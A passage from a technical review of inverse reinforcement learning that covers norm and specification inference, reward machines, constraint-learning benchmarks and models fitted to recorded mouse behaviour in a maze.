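A second experiment produced norms closer to those people would recognise. Scheutz and Little took two complete shopping trips with different shopping lists and found the squares that both shoppers had visited. Between one shared square and the next, their program identified the facts that had changed in both trips and listed each change as a candidate obligation. The resulting obligations were that a shopper must at some point have a basket, have food in it, pay, and be at the exit.

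These rules are readable, and a robot could use them to explain itself, for instance by saying it had to pay before leaving. Unlike the table of squares, they could also carry over to a store with a different layout. But two trips are very little evidence. If both shoppers had happened to buy lettuce, the same procedure would have made buying lettuce an obligation. The experiment also ends when the program proposes the rules, so it does not test whether a learner following them would behave well.

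The supermarket could still be used for a proper test. Its monitors can already track norms that depend on the past, and a designer could omit from the state whether the shopper has paid. Norm inference, behavioural cloning and IRL with suitable features could then learn from the same trips, including some with accidents, and be tested in the same new store. Alcaraz complains that researchers in this field often build an environment for a single paper and do not share it, and calls for a public set of environments with data from which programs can learn norms. Scheutz and Little have made their supermarket available to others.

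Better data might help as much as a better comparison of the methods. Kasenberg and Scheutz suggested in 2017 that a learner could invent new situations and ask the demonstrator what to do in them, which would help it tell apart rules that the original records cannot separate. Researchers are still working on learning by asking, as in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026). For the cleaning robot, one question about a person with a broom would have been enough to distinguish "keep vacuuming until the room is clean" from "the room is always clean".

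## Simulated tests of reward learning with memory

*Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017) introduced a task in which a robot on a grid must reach a charger without touching lava. If the robot steps in water, it must cross a drying tile before it charges. A reward that depends only on the current tile cannot express the rule about water, because whether the robot may charge depends on where it has been. Three later papers used the task, with small changes, to test learners that use IRL's reasoning but let the objective depend on the past.

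### Rules that random movement rarely satisfies

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues learn a specification, which is a set of acceptable paths, instead of a reward for each tile. A path in the set gets a reward of 1 and any other path gets 0. Because the reward is for the whole path, it can depend on anything that happened along the way.

To score a candidate rule, they adapt maximum entropy IRL so that its model of the demonstrator succeeds as often as the real one. Suppose that random movement satisfies the rule with probability q, and that a share p of the n recorded paths satisfies it. The logarithm of the rule's score is then

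n [p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))].

A rule scores well if the demonstrator often satisfies it and random movement rarely does. With five demonstrations, a rule that all five satisfy and that random movement satisfies 10% of the time scores 5 ln 10, or 11.5. A stricter rule that random movement satisfies only 1% of the time scores 15.9 even if one of the five demonstrations breaks it, which makes it about 80 times as likely as the first. The method can therefore learn a rule from someone who sometimes fails to follow it.

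The formula also gives high scores to rules that the demonstrator breaks more often than chance, so a rule and its opposite get the same score, as with the backwards robot. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the demonstrator does at least as well as random movement. Mindermann and Armstrong say that this same weak assumption cannot be inferred from behaviour.

Norm inference makes much the same comparison with random behaviour, yet Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues describe their own method as in the spirit of IRL. Both methods refine IRL because they explain behaviour as the pursuit of a hidden objective.

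In the test, the robot already had rules to reach a charger and avoid lava, and an operator gave five demonstrations to teach it about the water. The candidates were 930 formulas built from the four tile colours and a few logical operators. Among rules that the same demonstrations satisfy, the strictest always scores highest, so the program could skip most of the others. It calculated q for 172 formulas and returned exactly the right rule in about 95 seconds. This result depended on the limited list of candidates, because a rule that allowed only the five demonstrated paths would have been stricter and scored higher than every formula on the list.

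Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues also argue that numerical rewards are brittle. They removed the water from the task and ran maximum entropy IRL on the rest, with a discount of 0.69 per step. Using the learned reward, the robot went round the lava to a charger. When they deleted one charger, the robot went through the lava under the same reward. At that discount, a reward five steps away counts for less than a sixth of its value, so reaching a charger sooner can outweigh the penalty for crossing lava. A specification prevents this because a path through lava earns 0 however soon it reaches the charger.

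This failure comes from letting the robot trade off lava against chargers. Memory plays no part, since both are facts about the current tile. But under a specification that forbids all trades, if the only way to a charger leads through lava, every path earns 0, and the robot has no reason to wait beside the lava instead of walking into it.

### Bad luck and bad choices

The 2017 formula goes wrong when chance plays a large part, because it treats a lucky outcome as something the demonstrator could have chosen. It expects a robot in a strong wind to plan as if the wind will not blow. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2019), in *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, correct this. Their model works backwards from the end of each path, which is worth θ if it satisfies the rule and 0 if it does not. Where the world decides what happens next, the model averages over the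 outcomes. Where the robot decides, it takes each action a with probability proportional to exp(Q(a)), and the value of being in that position is

V = ln Σ exp(Q(a)).

Here θ serves the same purpose as α in the Boltzmann formula. The program adjusts θ until the model succeeds as often as the demonstrator did.

Q is hard to compute because it depends on the whole path so far. With four moves, a wind that either blows or does not, and ten steps, there are 8¹⁰ possible sequences, or just over a billion. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia merge the branches that have the same consequences. Once the robot has touched lava, for instance, nothing it does later can change the result, so a single 0 replaces everything after that point. For the full task, 577 nodes were enough. They prove that if a fixed finite automaton can check the rule, the merged structure grows at most linearly with the length of the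 path.

The model was tested on six recorded paths with a limit of ten steps. One path failed because the robot kept slipping to the left and ran out of time to dry off. The table gives the log likelihood of the six paths under each candidate rule, relative to random movement.

| Candidate rule | Relative log likelihood |
|---|---|
| Avoid lava | −22 |
| Do not recharge while wet | −10 |
| Avoid lava, and do not recharge while wet | −2 |
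| Avoid lava, and recharge | 4 |
| Recharge | 5 |
| Recharge, but not while wet | 15 |
| All three | 27 |

Despite the failed path, the full task is about 160,000 (e¹²) times as likely as the runner-up. On its own, the rule about lava does much worse than random movement, probably because a robot that cared only about avoiding lava would have stayed further from it. A learner that tested each rule separately would therefore have rejected this one, even though adding it to the other two raises the score by 12.

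They also compared the two models on a single path in which the wind had kept the robot from completing its task. Under the causal model, the true task was more than three times as likely as the alternatives. The 2017 model ranked it last, by a very small margin, and ranked every candidate below random movement. So the causal model can identify what a demonstrator was trying to do even when the demonstrator never succeeded, as a person watching could.

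### Finding the memory without a list

In the 2019 test, the researchers wrote the list of candidates and included the right one. A real learner would have to search among infinitely many possible automata. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues, 2021) uses the demonstrator's odd choices to guide the search.

Suppose a robot slips into the water, visits a drying tile and then heads for the charger, and the program's current guess is "avoid lava and recharge". The detour is surprising under that guess because there was a shorter way. The causal model measures the surprise as the negative logarithm of the recorded path's probability. It also identifies the point where the robot's choice was hardest to explain and generates a path the robot could have taken from there, such as going straight to the charger. The program assumes this path would have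 failed, adds it to a list of examples, and looks for a small automaton that agrees with the whole list. The next guess then has to distinguish a wet robot from a dry one.

The program repeats this many times and sometimes returns to an earlier guess, so one bad guess does not ruin the search. It looks for the automaton with the lowest sum of length and remaining surprise.

In one test, the program started with the rules about lava and chargers and saw one unfinished path. It found a probable automaton in fewer than six rounds. In another, it started with no rules and saw two complete paths. It learned that a wet robot must dry off before charging and that no later action makes up for touching lava. In both tests, it needed fewer guesses than a program that tried automata in order of size or one that chose at random which step to question.

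Kasenberg and colleagues had objected that an IRL designer must decide in advance what the learner should remember. Nobody did so in this test, although the program still had some help. It could recognise the coloured tiles, ignored the plain ones and treated consecutive tiles of the same colour as one. Its best automata also differed from the true one, mostly in what they allowed after a tile that effectively ended the robot's chances of success on this map. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues regard this as a fundamental limit of demonstrations. For example, nobody can learn that a task forbids lava by watching demonstrations on a map that has none.

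### Bayesian IRL for reward machines

All these learners treat a task as either done or not done. Topper and colleagues extend Bayesian IRL to reward machines, which can also express that one result is worth twice as much as another.

Each entry in their record contains the state, the sequence of events up to that point and the action. To test a candidate machine, the program runs the recorded events through it and groups the actions by state and resulting node. It can then apply the Boltzmann formula as usual.

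This solves the puzzle of the coffee robot, which seemed to a memoryless observer to have no reward. The robot's behaviour and the formula are the same as before, but the turns are now grouped by the machine's two nodes, "no coffee" and "coffee". With α = 2 again, turning left without coffee has probability 0.71 and turning right with coffee has probability 0.75, so a pair of turns has probability 0.53. Without any reward, a pair has probability 0.25. After ten pairs, the coffee machine is about 2,000 times as likely as no reward.

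The posterior probability of a machine is proportional to this likelihood times a prior. Topper and colleagues chose a prior that favours simple machines. For each node and event, it assigns probability 3/4 to no reward and 3/5 to staying at the same node.

Bayesian IRL often averages many probable rewards, but it is not clear what the average of two machines would be, so the program looks for the single most probable machine. It uses simulated annealing, a random search that accepts worse candidates often at first and rarely later. The program starts with a random machine, changes some of its transitions and rewards, and calculates the best plan for the new machine. If the new machine scores higher, the program accepts it. Otherwise, the program accepts it with a probability that depends on how much lower it scores. Early versions changed one entry at a time and got stuck, so the final version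 changes about half the entries at first and one or two by the end.

With α set at 50, even similar machines have very different likelihoods, which can also trap the search. Topper and colleagues raise the likelihood to the power 1/T, where T is a temperature that falls during the search, but leave the prior unchanged so that it still influences the result. At the lowest temperature in the recharging test, T = 200, a record of 25,000 steps has only as much weight against the prior as 125 steps normally would. Although the program is Bayesian in form, its final choice depends heavily on this setting.

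The tests used three worlds: the one with the robot and the charger, one where a robot delivers coffee without stepping on decorations, and a version of the second world with two coffee machines, where strong coffee is worth 2 and weak coffee 1. In each, the program inferred a reward machine, planned the best behaviour for it and acted for 100 episodes.

| Task | Nodes in the machine | Recorded episodes | Expert's average reward | Learner's average reward |
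|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recharging | 3 | 1,000 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| One coffee | 3 | 100 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Two coffees | 4 | 300 | 1.37 | 2.0 |

The learner beats the expert on both coffee tasks because Topper and colleagues made the expert noisy. The learner treats the expert's mistakes as noise and then plans without making them, whereas behavioural cloning would have copied them.

On the first coffee task, the program recovered the true machine exactly. On the second, it made one error, which did not affect the best plan. The perfect score on the recharging task overstates what the program learned, because the learned machine rewards a robot for charging while wet. The program missed the rule that makes this task a test of memory. The expert rarely got wet, so the record contained little evidence about the rule. The mistake did not lower the score because the best route in the test crossed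 no water. On a map with a stream in front of the charger, the learner would have crossed the stream and charged while wet.

In 2017, a program learned the rule about water from five paths that an operator had chosen for that purpose, though it also knew the rest of the task and had only 930 candidates to choose from. Here, a thousand episodes of ordinary competent behaviour were not enough. For learning a rule about rare events, whether the events occur in the record seems to matter more than the record's length.

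Topper and colleagues also gave the program information that a learner would normally lack: the number of nodes, the set of possible reward values and the labels for events. They did not compare the program with a rival method. They judged the 2017 method of Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues too slow, because it first works out which candidates imply which others, and millions of candidate machines form trillions of pairs. That reason is fair, but it does not apply to the 2021 search, which skips this step. They could have run the 2021 search on the tasks with one kind of success, though not on the task with two grades of coffee.

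### How much of the advantage is memory

Topper and colleagues did not run memoryless IRL either. They relied on *Active Task-Inference-Guided Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Memarian, Xu and colleagues, 2020), which compared three learners in a simulated world where an aerial vehicle flies over buildings, trees, barrels and stones. The hardest of the three tasks was to visit them in that order and then return to buildings. Any other order counted as failure.

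The first learner was memoryless IRL with a neural network as its reward. The second added four bits to the state to record whether the vehicle had visited each of the four kinds of region. The third learned an automaton and added its current node to the state. On ten new maps, memoryless IRL completed the three tasks 0.2%, 2% and 0.3% of the time. The learner with four added bits completed them 93%, 89% and 11% of the time. The automaton learner completed the first task 95% of the time and the hardest 96%.

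The automaton learner had an important advantage because it could propose sequences of regions to test. The demonstrator tried each sequence, and the environment signaled whether it completed the task. Topper and colleagues point out that these signals implicitly give the learner information about the reward, which IRL is supposed to infer. If the learned policy still failed too often, the learner also received an example of where its automaton was wrong.

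The learner with four bits is therefore the better evidence about memory. It had no such answers and still went from almost complete failure to about 90% success on two of the tasks. But its failure on the third task supports the critics. The four bits cannot record that the vehicle has returned to buildings, because the bit for buildings was already set on the first visit. One more bit would have distinguished every stage of a successful trip, but the designer would have had to know that the task ended with a second visit.

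Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis (2021), in *Learning from Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic*, report an even larger advantage in the number of demonstrations needed. Signal temporal logic is similar to linear temporal logic but applies to measured quantities. It can grade a path by the margin by which it satisfies a formula, such as how far the robot stayed from the nearest obstacle. On a five-by-five grid, their method needed 3 demonstrations, while maximum causal entropy IRL needed 70. On a larger grid, where an agent crosses a frozen lake with holes in it, the numbers were 5 and 800.

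But in this method the user writes the formulas, so this part of it relies on instruction instead of inference. On the grids, the formulas were to avoid the obstacles, reach the goal and do so quickly, which fully describes the task. The program uses them to rank the demonstrations, then credits the squares on good paths and penalises the squares where bad paths broke a rule. The IRL program had to infer the task from behaviour. The gap of 795 demonstrations is therefore a good measure of how much work a few written rules can save, but it is no evidence that logic is better than reward for learning from behaviour.

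Most of these tasks did not need memory, but Puranic and colleagues also tested a grid with two goals, where the IRL program failed to recover a suitable reward. Their own program learned a route to each goal separately, joined the routes in every possible order and used the formulas to choose between the results. It handled the sequence well, but it had not learned from the demonstrations that the task involved a sequence.

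### What later learners still need

In much of the work since 2024, researchers have tried to remove the help that Topper and colleagues gave their program. In *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines*, Dewidar and Umili (2025) train a neural network that learns to recognise events and track them with an automaton, using only coordinates or 64-by-64-pixel images. The network represents each transition as a set of probabilities, so it can be trained with ordinary gradient methods. A temperature setting pushes those probabilities towards 0 or 1 until the network behaves much like a normal automaton. It generally earned more reward than recurrent networks, most clearly on tasks where the agent had to avoid certain items.

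Allowing the automaton 30 nodes instead of 5 made little difference, so a designer may not need to know the right number for this kind of learner. But Dewidar and Umili set the number of event types to its true value, which they call unrealistic. More importantly, the network learns by predicting rewards the agent receives. It removes the need for labels in reinforcement learning, but it cannot infer what somebody wants from watching them. The same is true of *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026), where the agent also receives the reward at each step.

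Shehab and colleagues come closer to what IRL needs, since their 2026 method is given neither rewards nor labels. In one test, a warehouse robot goes back and forth between a pick-up point and a drop-off point while avoiding a danger zone. More than 150,000 possible machines fit the robot's behaviour after histories of up to three steps. By choosing which longer histories to ask about, the program found the true machine, apart from the names of its parts, in all 15 trials. Asking about random histories did not narrow down the candidates. Topper and colleagues' method needed much more help with labels and nodes, but it could work from a finite record of a noisy expert instead of exact probabilities.

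*Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Wu, Liu and Zhang, 2025) presents a method that infers machines up to a thousand times faster than earlier methods, again from records that include rewards and labels. The paper also raises a problem for IRL with an example in which an agent has to fetch a key, use it to enter a locked room with a toilet, and then sit on a sofa elsewhere. The agent can see only which room it is in. The smallest reward machine for this task has two nodes, one for before the toilet and one for after. It does not record whether the agent has the key, because the key affects which doors open, not what earns a reward. Wu and colleagues therefore use a second machine to record facts about the world.

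They can distinguish the two kinds of memory because they observe the rewards. An observer who sees only behaviour would notice that the agent acts differently in the corridor once it has the key. If the recorded state omitted the key, a learner whose only memory was in its reward function could infer that the agent wants the key for its own sake, and would then fetch a key even in a building where every door was open.

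## Benchmarks for learning constraints instead of rewards

Constraint inference treats the demonstrator's goal as known and learns what they refuse to do in pursuing it. For example, a person hurrying for a train wants to reach the platform quickly but will not push anyone down the stairs. This approach competes with reward learning as a description of human norms. A strict constraint holds however large the gain from breaking it, whereas in a reward function a large enough gain can outweigh any finite penalty.

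### Learning a limit from a detour

A constrained MDP has a cost c as well as a reward r. The agent looks for the policy that does the following:

maximise E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ ε.

Costs are never negative, so ε = 0 gives a hard constraint, which the agent may never break. A positive ε gives a soft constraint, which limits only the average cost, as the delivery robot's 10% limit on breakages did.

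The inverse problem is to infer c from the demonstrator's behaviour. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) explains that researchers usually assume the reward is known, because many combinations of rewards and constraints would explain the same behaviour. Under this assumption, when the demonstrator passes up reward, that is evidence of a constraint.

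Suppose a hospital robot can reach the pharmacy through a ward of sleeping patients, for a reward of 2, or by a longer corridor, for a reward of 1. The demonstrator always takes the corridor. The usual algorithm works as follows:

1. Find the best policy with no constraint. It goes through the ward.
2. Compare it with the demonstrator, and raise the cost of places that the learner visits and the demonstrator does not. Here that is the ward.
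3. Find the best policy for the reward r − λc. The multiplier λ is the price of a unit of cost. The program raises it while the policy exceeds the limit and lowers it when there is room to spare.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the learner behaves like the demonstrator.

On a larger map, the learner would find a new short cut in each round and close it in the next.

Learning constraints from demonstrations refines IRL by inferring a hidden limit instead of a hidden reward. But it can detect only limits that make the demonstrator give up some reward. If someone avoids a hospital ward by taking a corridor that is also quicker, their route doesn't reveal whether the ward is off limits. The method also assumes that the demonstrator's reward is known, which is a strong assumption for people, who may take a longer route because they enjoy the walk.

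### The 2022 benchmark

Before 2022, researchers mostly tested these methods in environments they had built themselves. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo et al., 2022) provided a common set of tasks. Five use simulated robots that must not cross a line. In most of them, the robot earns reward for the distance it covers, and the line blocks the easier direction. In the pendulum task, a cart balancing a pole can earn ten times as much reward on the left but must not go too far that way.

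Two further tasks put a simulated car into recorded traffic from German motorways. One sets a maximum speed of 40 metres per second (144 km/h), and the other sets a minimum gap of 20 metres. Liu and colleagues had tried stricter limits, but many of the recorded cars already started above 35 metres per second. With a minimum gap of 60 metres, about what the two-second rule requires at those speeds, even a program given the limit kept driving off the road. The demonstrators are programs trained with the limits built in, rather than the recorded drivers, because nobody knows the exact limits that real drivers observe.

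The benchmark compares four methods:

- GACL adds a penalty directly to the reward and has no multiplier.
- BC2L trains a classifier to tell the expert's actions from the learner's and uses its output as the cost.
- MECL looks for the constraint that makes the expert's behaviour most likely, using the maximum entropy model from IRL.
- VICRL, which Liu and colleagues introduced, does the same but learns a probability distribution over constraints.

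The table gives the average reward each method collected before its first violation, over 100 runs. Brackets show the share of runs that broke the limit.

| Task | GACL | BC2L | MECL | VICRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 3,480 (0%) | 870 (47%) | 3,020 (40%) | 3,810 (0%) |
| Ant | 7,210 (0%) | 12,000 (0%) | 8,550 (0%) | 13,700 (2%) |
| Pendulum | 0.85 (100%) | 5.73 (58%) | 1.02 (73%) | 6.64 (39%) |
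| Walker | 28 (0%) | 49 (0%) | 127 (19%) | 93 (7%) |
| Swimmer | 578 (42%) | 141 (84%) | 64 (88%) | 191 (59%) |
| Motorway, speed | −19.3 (14%) | −0.3 (33%) | 1.0 (31%) | −0.9 (24%) |
| Motorway, gap | −17.0 (19%) | 3.8 (33%) | 2.2 (41%) | 4.6 (31%) |

VICRL had the highest reward in four of the seven tasks, but it broke the limit in about a quarter of the speed runs and a third of the gap runs. GACL had the lowest violation rate, or tied for it, in six tasks. On the motorway it did this by driving very badly, which Liu and colleagues attribute to putting the penalty directly into the reward. But GACL had both the highest reward and the lowest violation rate in the Swimmer task, so the benchmark does not show whether penalties or constraints work better.

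It also does not test limits that depend on past events, because every limit concerns the robot's current position, speed or distance from other cars. *ILCL* (2025) addresses history-dependent limits by learning logical constraints on sequences of events. It transfers these constraints to newly generated environments and compares them with Markovian constraints and IRL.

### Why learned limits are too wide

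Liu and colleagues also ran the four methods on seven-by-seven grids, where they could draw the learned constraint next to the true one. Every method except GACL learned a policy close to the expert's. But in most cases the learned constraint covered more squares than the true one, even though MECL and VICRL include a term that favours small constraints.

A learner can match the expert and still get the constraint wrong, because forbidding a square that the best route never crosses doesn't change the route. If the expert's route uses 13 of the 49 squares, a learner could forbid the other 36 and still score perfectly on both of the benchmark's measures, since it would break no limits and earn as much as the expert. Scheutz and Little's supermarket learner did almost this when it treated every unseen action as forbidden. The mistake would show only if the robot started somewhere else.

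Overcautious learners can even score better. When Liu and colleagues added moderate noise to the robots' movements, MECL and BC2L broke the limits less often, because the noise led them to learn stricter constraints.

More demonstrations from different starting points would correct much of this excess, but some would remain. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) proves that even a perfect learner recovers a constraint that forbids more than the true one. For example, if a car needs 30 metres to stop at a certain speed, a good driver heading for a tree at that speed is never closer than 30 metres. The demonstrations therefore look the same whether the rule forbids hitting the tree or forbids every state from which a crash is inevitable. The learner recovers this larger set of forbidden states, which engineers call the backward reachable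 tube.

Qadri and colleagues checked this with a simulated car that had to steer around a circular obstacle on about 200 different trips. One version could turn and change speed quickly, and the other was more sluggish. For both, the learned constraint resembled the tube they computed separately, and it was larger for the sluggish car. For a robot agile enough to turn away at the last moment, the tube is almost the same as the obstacle. Qadri and colleagues note that researchers often test on such robots, which hides the difference between the two. This difference probably explains little of the excess on Liu and colleagues' grids, where a robot has no momentum.

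The result weakens the claim that constraints carry over to new settings better than rewards do. A car with better brakes might need only 10 metres to stop, but a constraint learned from the first car would still keep it 30 metres away. The learned constraint combines what the driver must avoid with the limits of the driver's car. Qadri and colleagues suggest learning from several vehicles and keeping only the states that all the learned constraints forbid. Varied demonstrations help IRL in a similar way.

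The demonstrations in this work contain no crashes, and researchers are still looking for better ways to learn constraints from safe behaviour alone. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) applies one such method to collision avoidance by a simulated quadcopter.

### Folding the limit into the reward

The usual algorithm for learning constraints has three nested searches, for a cost c, a multiplier λ and a policy. In *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024) show that the search for λ is often unnecessary. The policy depends on c and λ only through their product, so doubling c has the same effect as doubling λ. If c can be arbitrarily large, the algorithm can therefore drop λ and learn the whole penalty as a single function.

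Hugessen and colleagues prove that the two-level and three-level problems have the same value when the possible costs form a convex cone. In practice, this means that if the learner can represent a cost, it can also represent every positive multiple of it. If rewards and costs are also weighted sums of the same features, with no restriction on the weights, the problem is IRL with part of the reward already known.

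The condition fails if the cost is capped, as it is when a classifier outputs a number between 0 and 1. With a cap of 1 and no multiplier, the hospital robot's shortcut would still be worth 2 − 1 = 1, the same as the corridor.

Another difficulty with soft limits is that sometimes no penalty makes the best plan the only optimal one. For the delivery robot, driving fast gave 10 deliveries and a 15% risk of breakage, while driving carefully gave 6 and 5%. If the robot may choose at random, the best plan under a 10% limit is to drive fast half the time, for 8 deliveries on average. A penalty of 40 per breakage makes both ways of driving worth 4, so every mixture of them is equally good. With a smaller penalty the robot should always drive fast, and with a larger one it should always drive carefully. Most of these learners also get a bonus for varied behaviour, which breaks such ties.

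Hugessen and colleagues tested plain IRL on the benchmark's five robot tasks. Their basic version kept the penalty within a fixed range, which strictly violates their own condition. They summarised the results with four statistics, including the mean and median. On three of the four, the basic version broke limits significantly less often than MECL, and it generally earned more reward, though not always significantly more.

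An improved version discouraged penalties on anything the expert did, estimated future reward and future penalty separately, and periodically reset the last layer of the networks that choose actions and estimate future penalty. It earned significantly more reward than MECL on all four summaries and broke limits significantly less often on three. Most of the improvement in reward came from discouraging penalties on what the expert did.

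Liu and colleagues found that MECL performed best when some demonstrations broke the limit. Hugessen and colleagues repeated this test on the Half-Cheetah with 20%, 50% and 80% of the demonstrations unsafe. Their method and MECL both had violation rates near zero. Their method had a higher average reward at all three levels, but the difference was significant only at 20%.

These results make it hard to argue that learning constraints requires a special constrained algorithm. But Hugessen and colleagues acknowledge that the results do not show IRL is better. Their program used a different reinforcement learning method from the one in the benchmark's version of MECL, and when they rebuilt MECL with their own method, it did poorly. Results also varied widely between runs. Hugessen and colleagues left out VICRL, the benchmark's strongest method overall, because it learns a distribution over constraints.

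### When the reward changes

In *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) replied that the simpler method learns faster but sacrifices safety in new environments. The numbers in their main example, which has two paths, can be applied to the hospital robot. Suppose one learner infers a penalty of 1.5 for entering the ward, and another infers that the ward is off limits. Later the pharmacy becomes busier and the corridor more crowded, so the short cut is worth 2.5 and the corridor 0.5.

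| | Through the ward | By the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Reward in training | 2 | 1 |
| Reward in training, after the penalty | 0.5 | 1 |
| New reward | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| New reward, after the penalty | 1 | 0.5 |

During training, both learners take the corridor. After training, the learner with the penalty goes through the ward, while the one with the limit still goes around it.

Yue and colleagues found the same pattern on four grids. They raised the reward at the goal from 1 to between 2 and 15 and the chance of a random move from 5% to 10%. Policies based on the old penalties entered forbidden squares, while those based on the learned constraints eventually avoided them and earned about as much as the expert. On the Half-Cheetah, they increased the reward by only 10% and added noise to the robot's observations. The penalty again failed to keep the robot within its limit, while the constraint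 did better.

They also compared how much data each method needs. Ignoring constants, their upper bound for the constraint learner is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², which is about 11 at the discount of 0.7 used in their grids and 10,000 at a discount of 0.99. Because these are upper bounds, the real gap may be smaller, but the penalty learner converged faster in training.

The reply does not refute Hugessen and colleagues, who had already proposed transferring the learned penalty differently, by treating it as a cost and finding a new multiplier for each new task. In the hospital, any multiplier above 4/3 would send the robot back to the corridor, since 2.5 − 1.5 × 4/3 = 0.5. Yue and colleagues instead kept the penalty fixed, and on the Half-Cheetah they used the basic version of the method, not the improved one. However, if the learned cost is slightly above zero in places where the robot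 is allowed to go, finding a new multiplier with a limit of zero would close those places too, so someone has to decide how much cost to ignore.

Explicit constraints are also less reliable when they are soft. In one of Yue and colleagues' grids with a soft limit, the fixed penalty worked when the reward at the goal was 1.4 but failed at 1.6, while the learned constraint was still safe at 2. But a change in how the environment works can make a learned constraint fail. In another of their examples, entering a square has a true cost of 1 and the limit is 0.8, ignoring the discount. A learned cost of 0.85 is enough to keep the robot out. If the same move then reaches the square only 90% of the time, the expected learned cost falls to 0.765, so the constraint allows the move even though its expected true cost, 0.9, is still over the limit.

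These comparisons also favour constraint learning because, in the hard-constraint tests, the experimenters gave the demonstrator a limit that no reward could outweigh, which is what the constraint learner assumed. People's norms are often less absolute. A nurse who never cuts through the ward to save a minute might run through it to reach a patient whose heart has stopped, but a robot with a hard limit would still take the corridor.

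The demonstrations in the hospital show only that the demonstrator will accept a loss of 1 to avoid entering the ward. Any penalty above 1 for entering fits them, and so does an absolute ban. A learner that infers a penalty of 1.5 will enter too readily if the true limit is strict, and one that assumes a ban will never enter, even in an emergency. To find out which is right, an observer would need to see what the demonstrator does when avoiding the ward means a much larger loss.

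## Recorded behaviour of animals and people

Because the true reward of a mouse or a car buyer is unknown, researchers who study recorded behaviour fit a model to part of the record and check how well it predicts the choices in the rest. In simulations, experimenters can check the inferred reward against the true one.

Models are usually scored by held-out log-likelihood, which is the average natural logarithm of the probabilities the model gave to the actions the animal or person actually took in the reserved part of the record. A perfect model scores 0, and raising e to the power of the score gives a typical probability per choice. A score of −0.65 means about 52%, since e^−0.65 ≈ 0.52. Confident mistakes lower the score sharply. A model that gave 90% to the action taken in one choice and 10% to the action taken in the next would score −1.20, which means about 30% per choice, although the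 ordinary average of the two probabilities is 50%.

A high score is better evidence that a model predicts behaviour than that it has found the demonstrator's objective, because a model with the wrong objective can also score well.

### Ten thirsty mice

Most of these studies use the same recording of ten thirsty mice that roamed a maze in the dark for seven hours. The path from the entrance repeatedly splits in two, giving 63 junctions and 64 dead ends, or 127 nodes in total. One dead end has a water port that gives water at most once every 90 seconds, so whether a trip there is worthwhile depends on when the mouse last drank, which cannot be determined from its position alone.

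These mice are easier to predict because the maze gives them few moves to choose from. At a dead end they can only turn back, and at most junctions they have three options. In a long random walk through such a maze, about a quarter of the steps start at a dead end, so guessing at random among the open paths would score about −0.82, or 44% per choice. This is only a rough baseline, because real mice visit dead ends at a different rate.

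Early work on this maze modelled the reward as a mixture of a few reward maps whose weights change smoothly over time. In *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023) instead modelled the mouse as switching between separate goals, each with its own reward. The switches follow a Markov chain, so the chance of changing goals depends only on the present goal. Their model predicted behaviour better than the smooth one, both in the maze and on a simulated grid, and they conclude that goals change in steps. But some of the advantage did not come from switching, because on the grid their method was already ahead when each model had only one reward. They attribute this to a better way of solving the IRL problem.

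### What SWIRL remembers

These earlier studies used selected stretches of about 20 steps in which the mice behaved alike. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used 238 trajectories of 500 steps each. In its model, SWIRL ("switching IRL"), the Markov chain's chance of switching goals also depends on where the mouse is, so arriving at the water port can trigger a switch. The reward can also depend on the mouse's last few locations, which the model includes in the state (state augmentation).

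Ke and colleagues fitted SWIRL to 80% of the trajectories and tested it on the rest. With three goals, the inferred rewards were easy to identify as getting water, going home and exploring. When the mouse was exploring, the reward was 1.0 for leaving the water port and 0.4 for staying there, which makes sense given the 90-second rule. The version with two locations in its reward predicted better than the version with one, and they conclude that mice take at least two locations into account as they navigate.

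The better score shows only that rewards for moves fit these mice better than rewards for places. A reward for being at B after coming from A is a reward for the move from A to B, and an ordinary Markovian reward can already depend on the current state, the action and the next state. Once the mouse reaches B, it has collected that reward, and what it can still earn depends only on where it is now. While the goal stays the same, the model therefore makes the same prediction for a mouse at a junction whichever way it came.

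The previous location can affect the mouse's next choice only if the reward covers at least three locations in a row. Ke and colleagues tried rewards covering three and four locations, and both predicted better than a reward covering two. This is evidence of memory, though the memory may be simple. If mice seldom turn straight back, knowing where a mouse came from cuts its likely options at a junction from three to two. That would improve any model's predictions without showing what the mouse wants.

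Longer histories take more storage and computing time. A history of two locations has 16,129 possible combinations, and a history of four has about 260 million. Fitting on a graphics processor took up to half an hour with two locations and two to three hours with four. The maze itself requires far fewer combinations. It has 126 passages, each with two directions, so only 252 of the 16,129 pairs are moves that a mouse could make. But a history of a few steps cannot reliably show whether 90 seconds have passed since the last drink.

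### A network that learns what to remember

PRISM, a model by Sheng and colleagues, replaces the fixed window with a small recurrent network. The network reads the trajectory one step at a time, updates a running summary and gives each goal a weight. The weights determine how much each goal's policy contributes to the prediction.

The first test of PRISM used a simulated demonstrator that becomes more likely to give up with each barrier it meets. The demonstrator moves on a five-by-five grid, and the dataset has 1,024 trajectories. PRISM predicted held-out moves best, and the Markov chain of Zhu and colleagues did nearly as well. In a sample trajectory, PRISM's estimate of the current goal followed the hidden count of barriers and changed sharply after several had been met.

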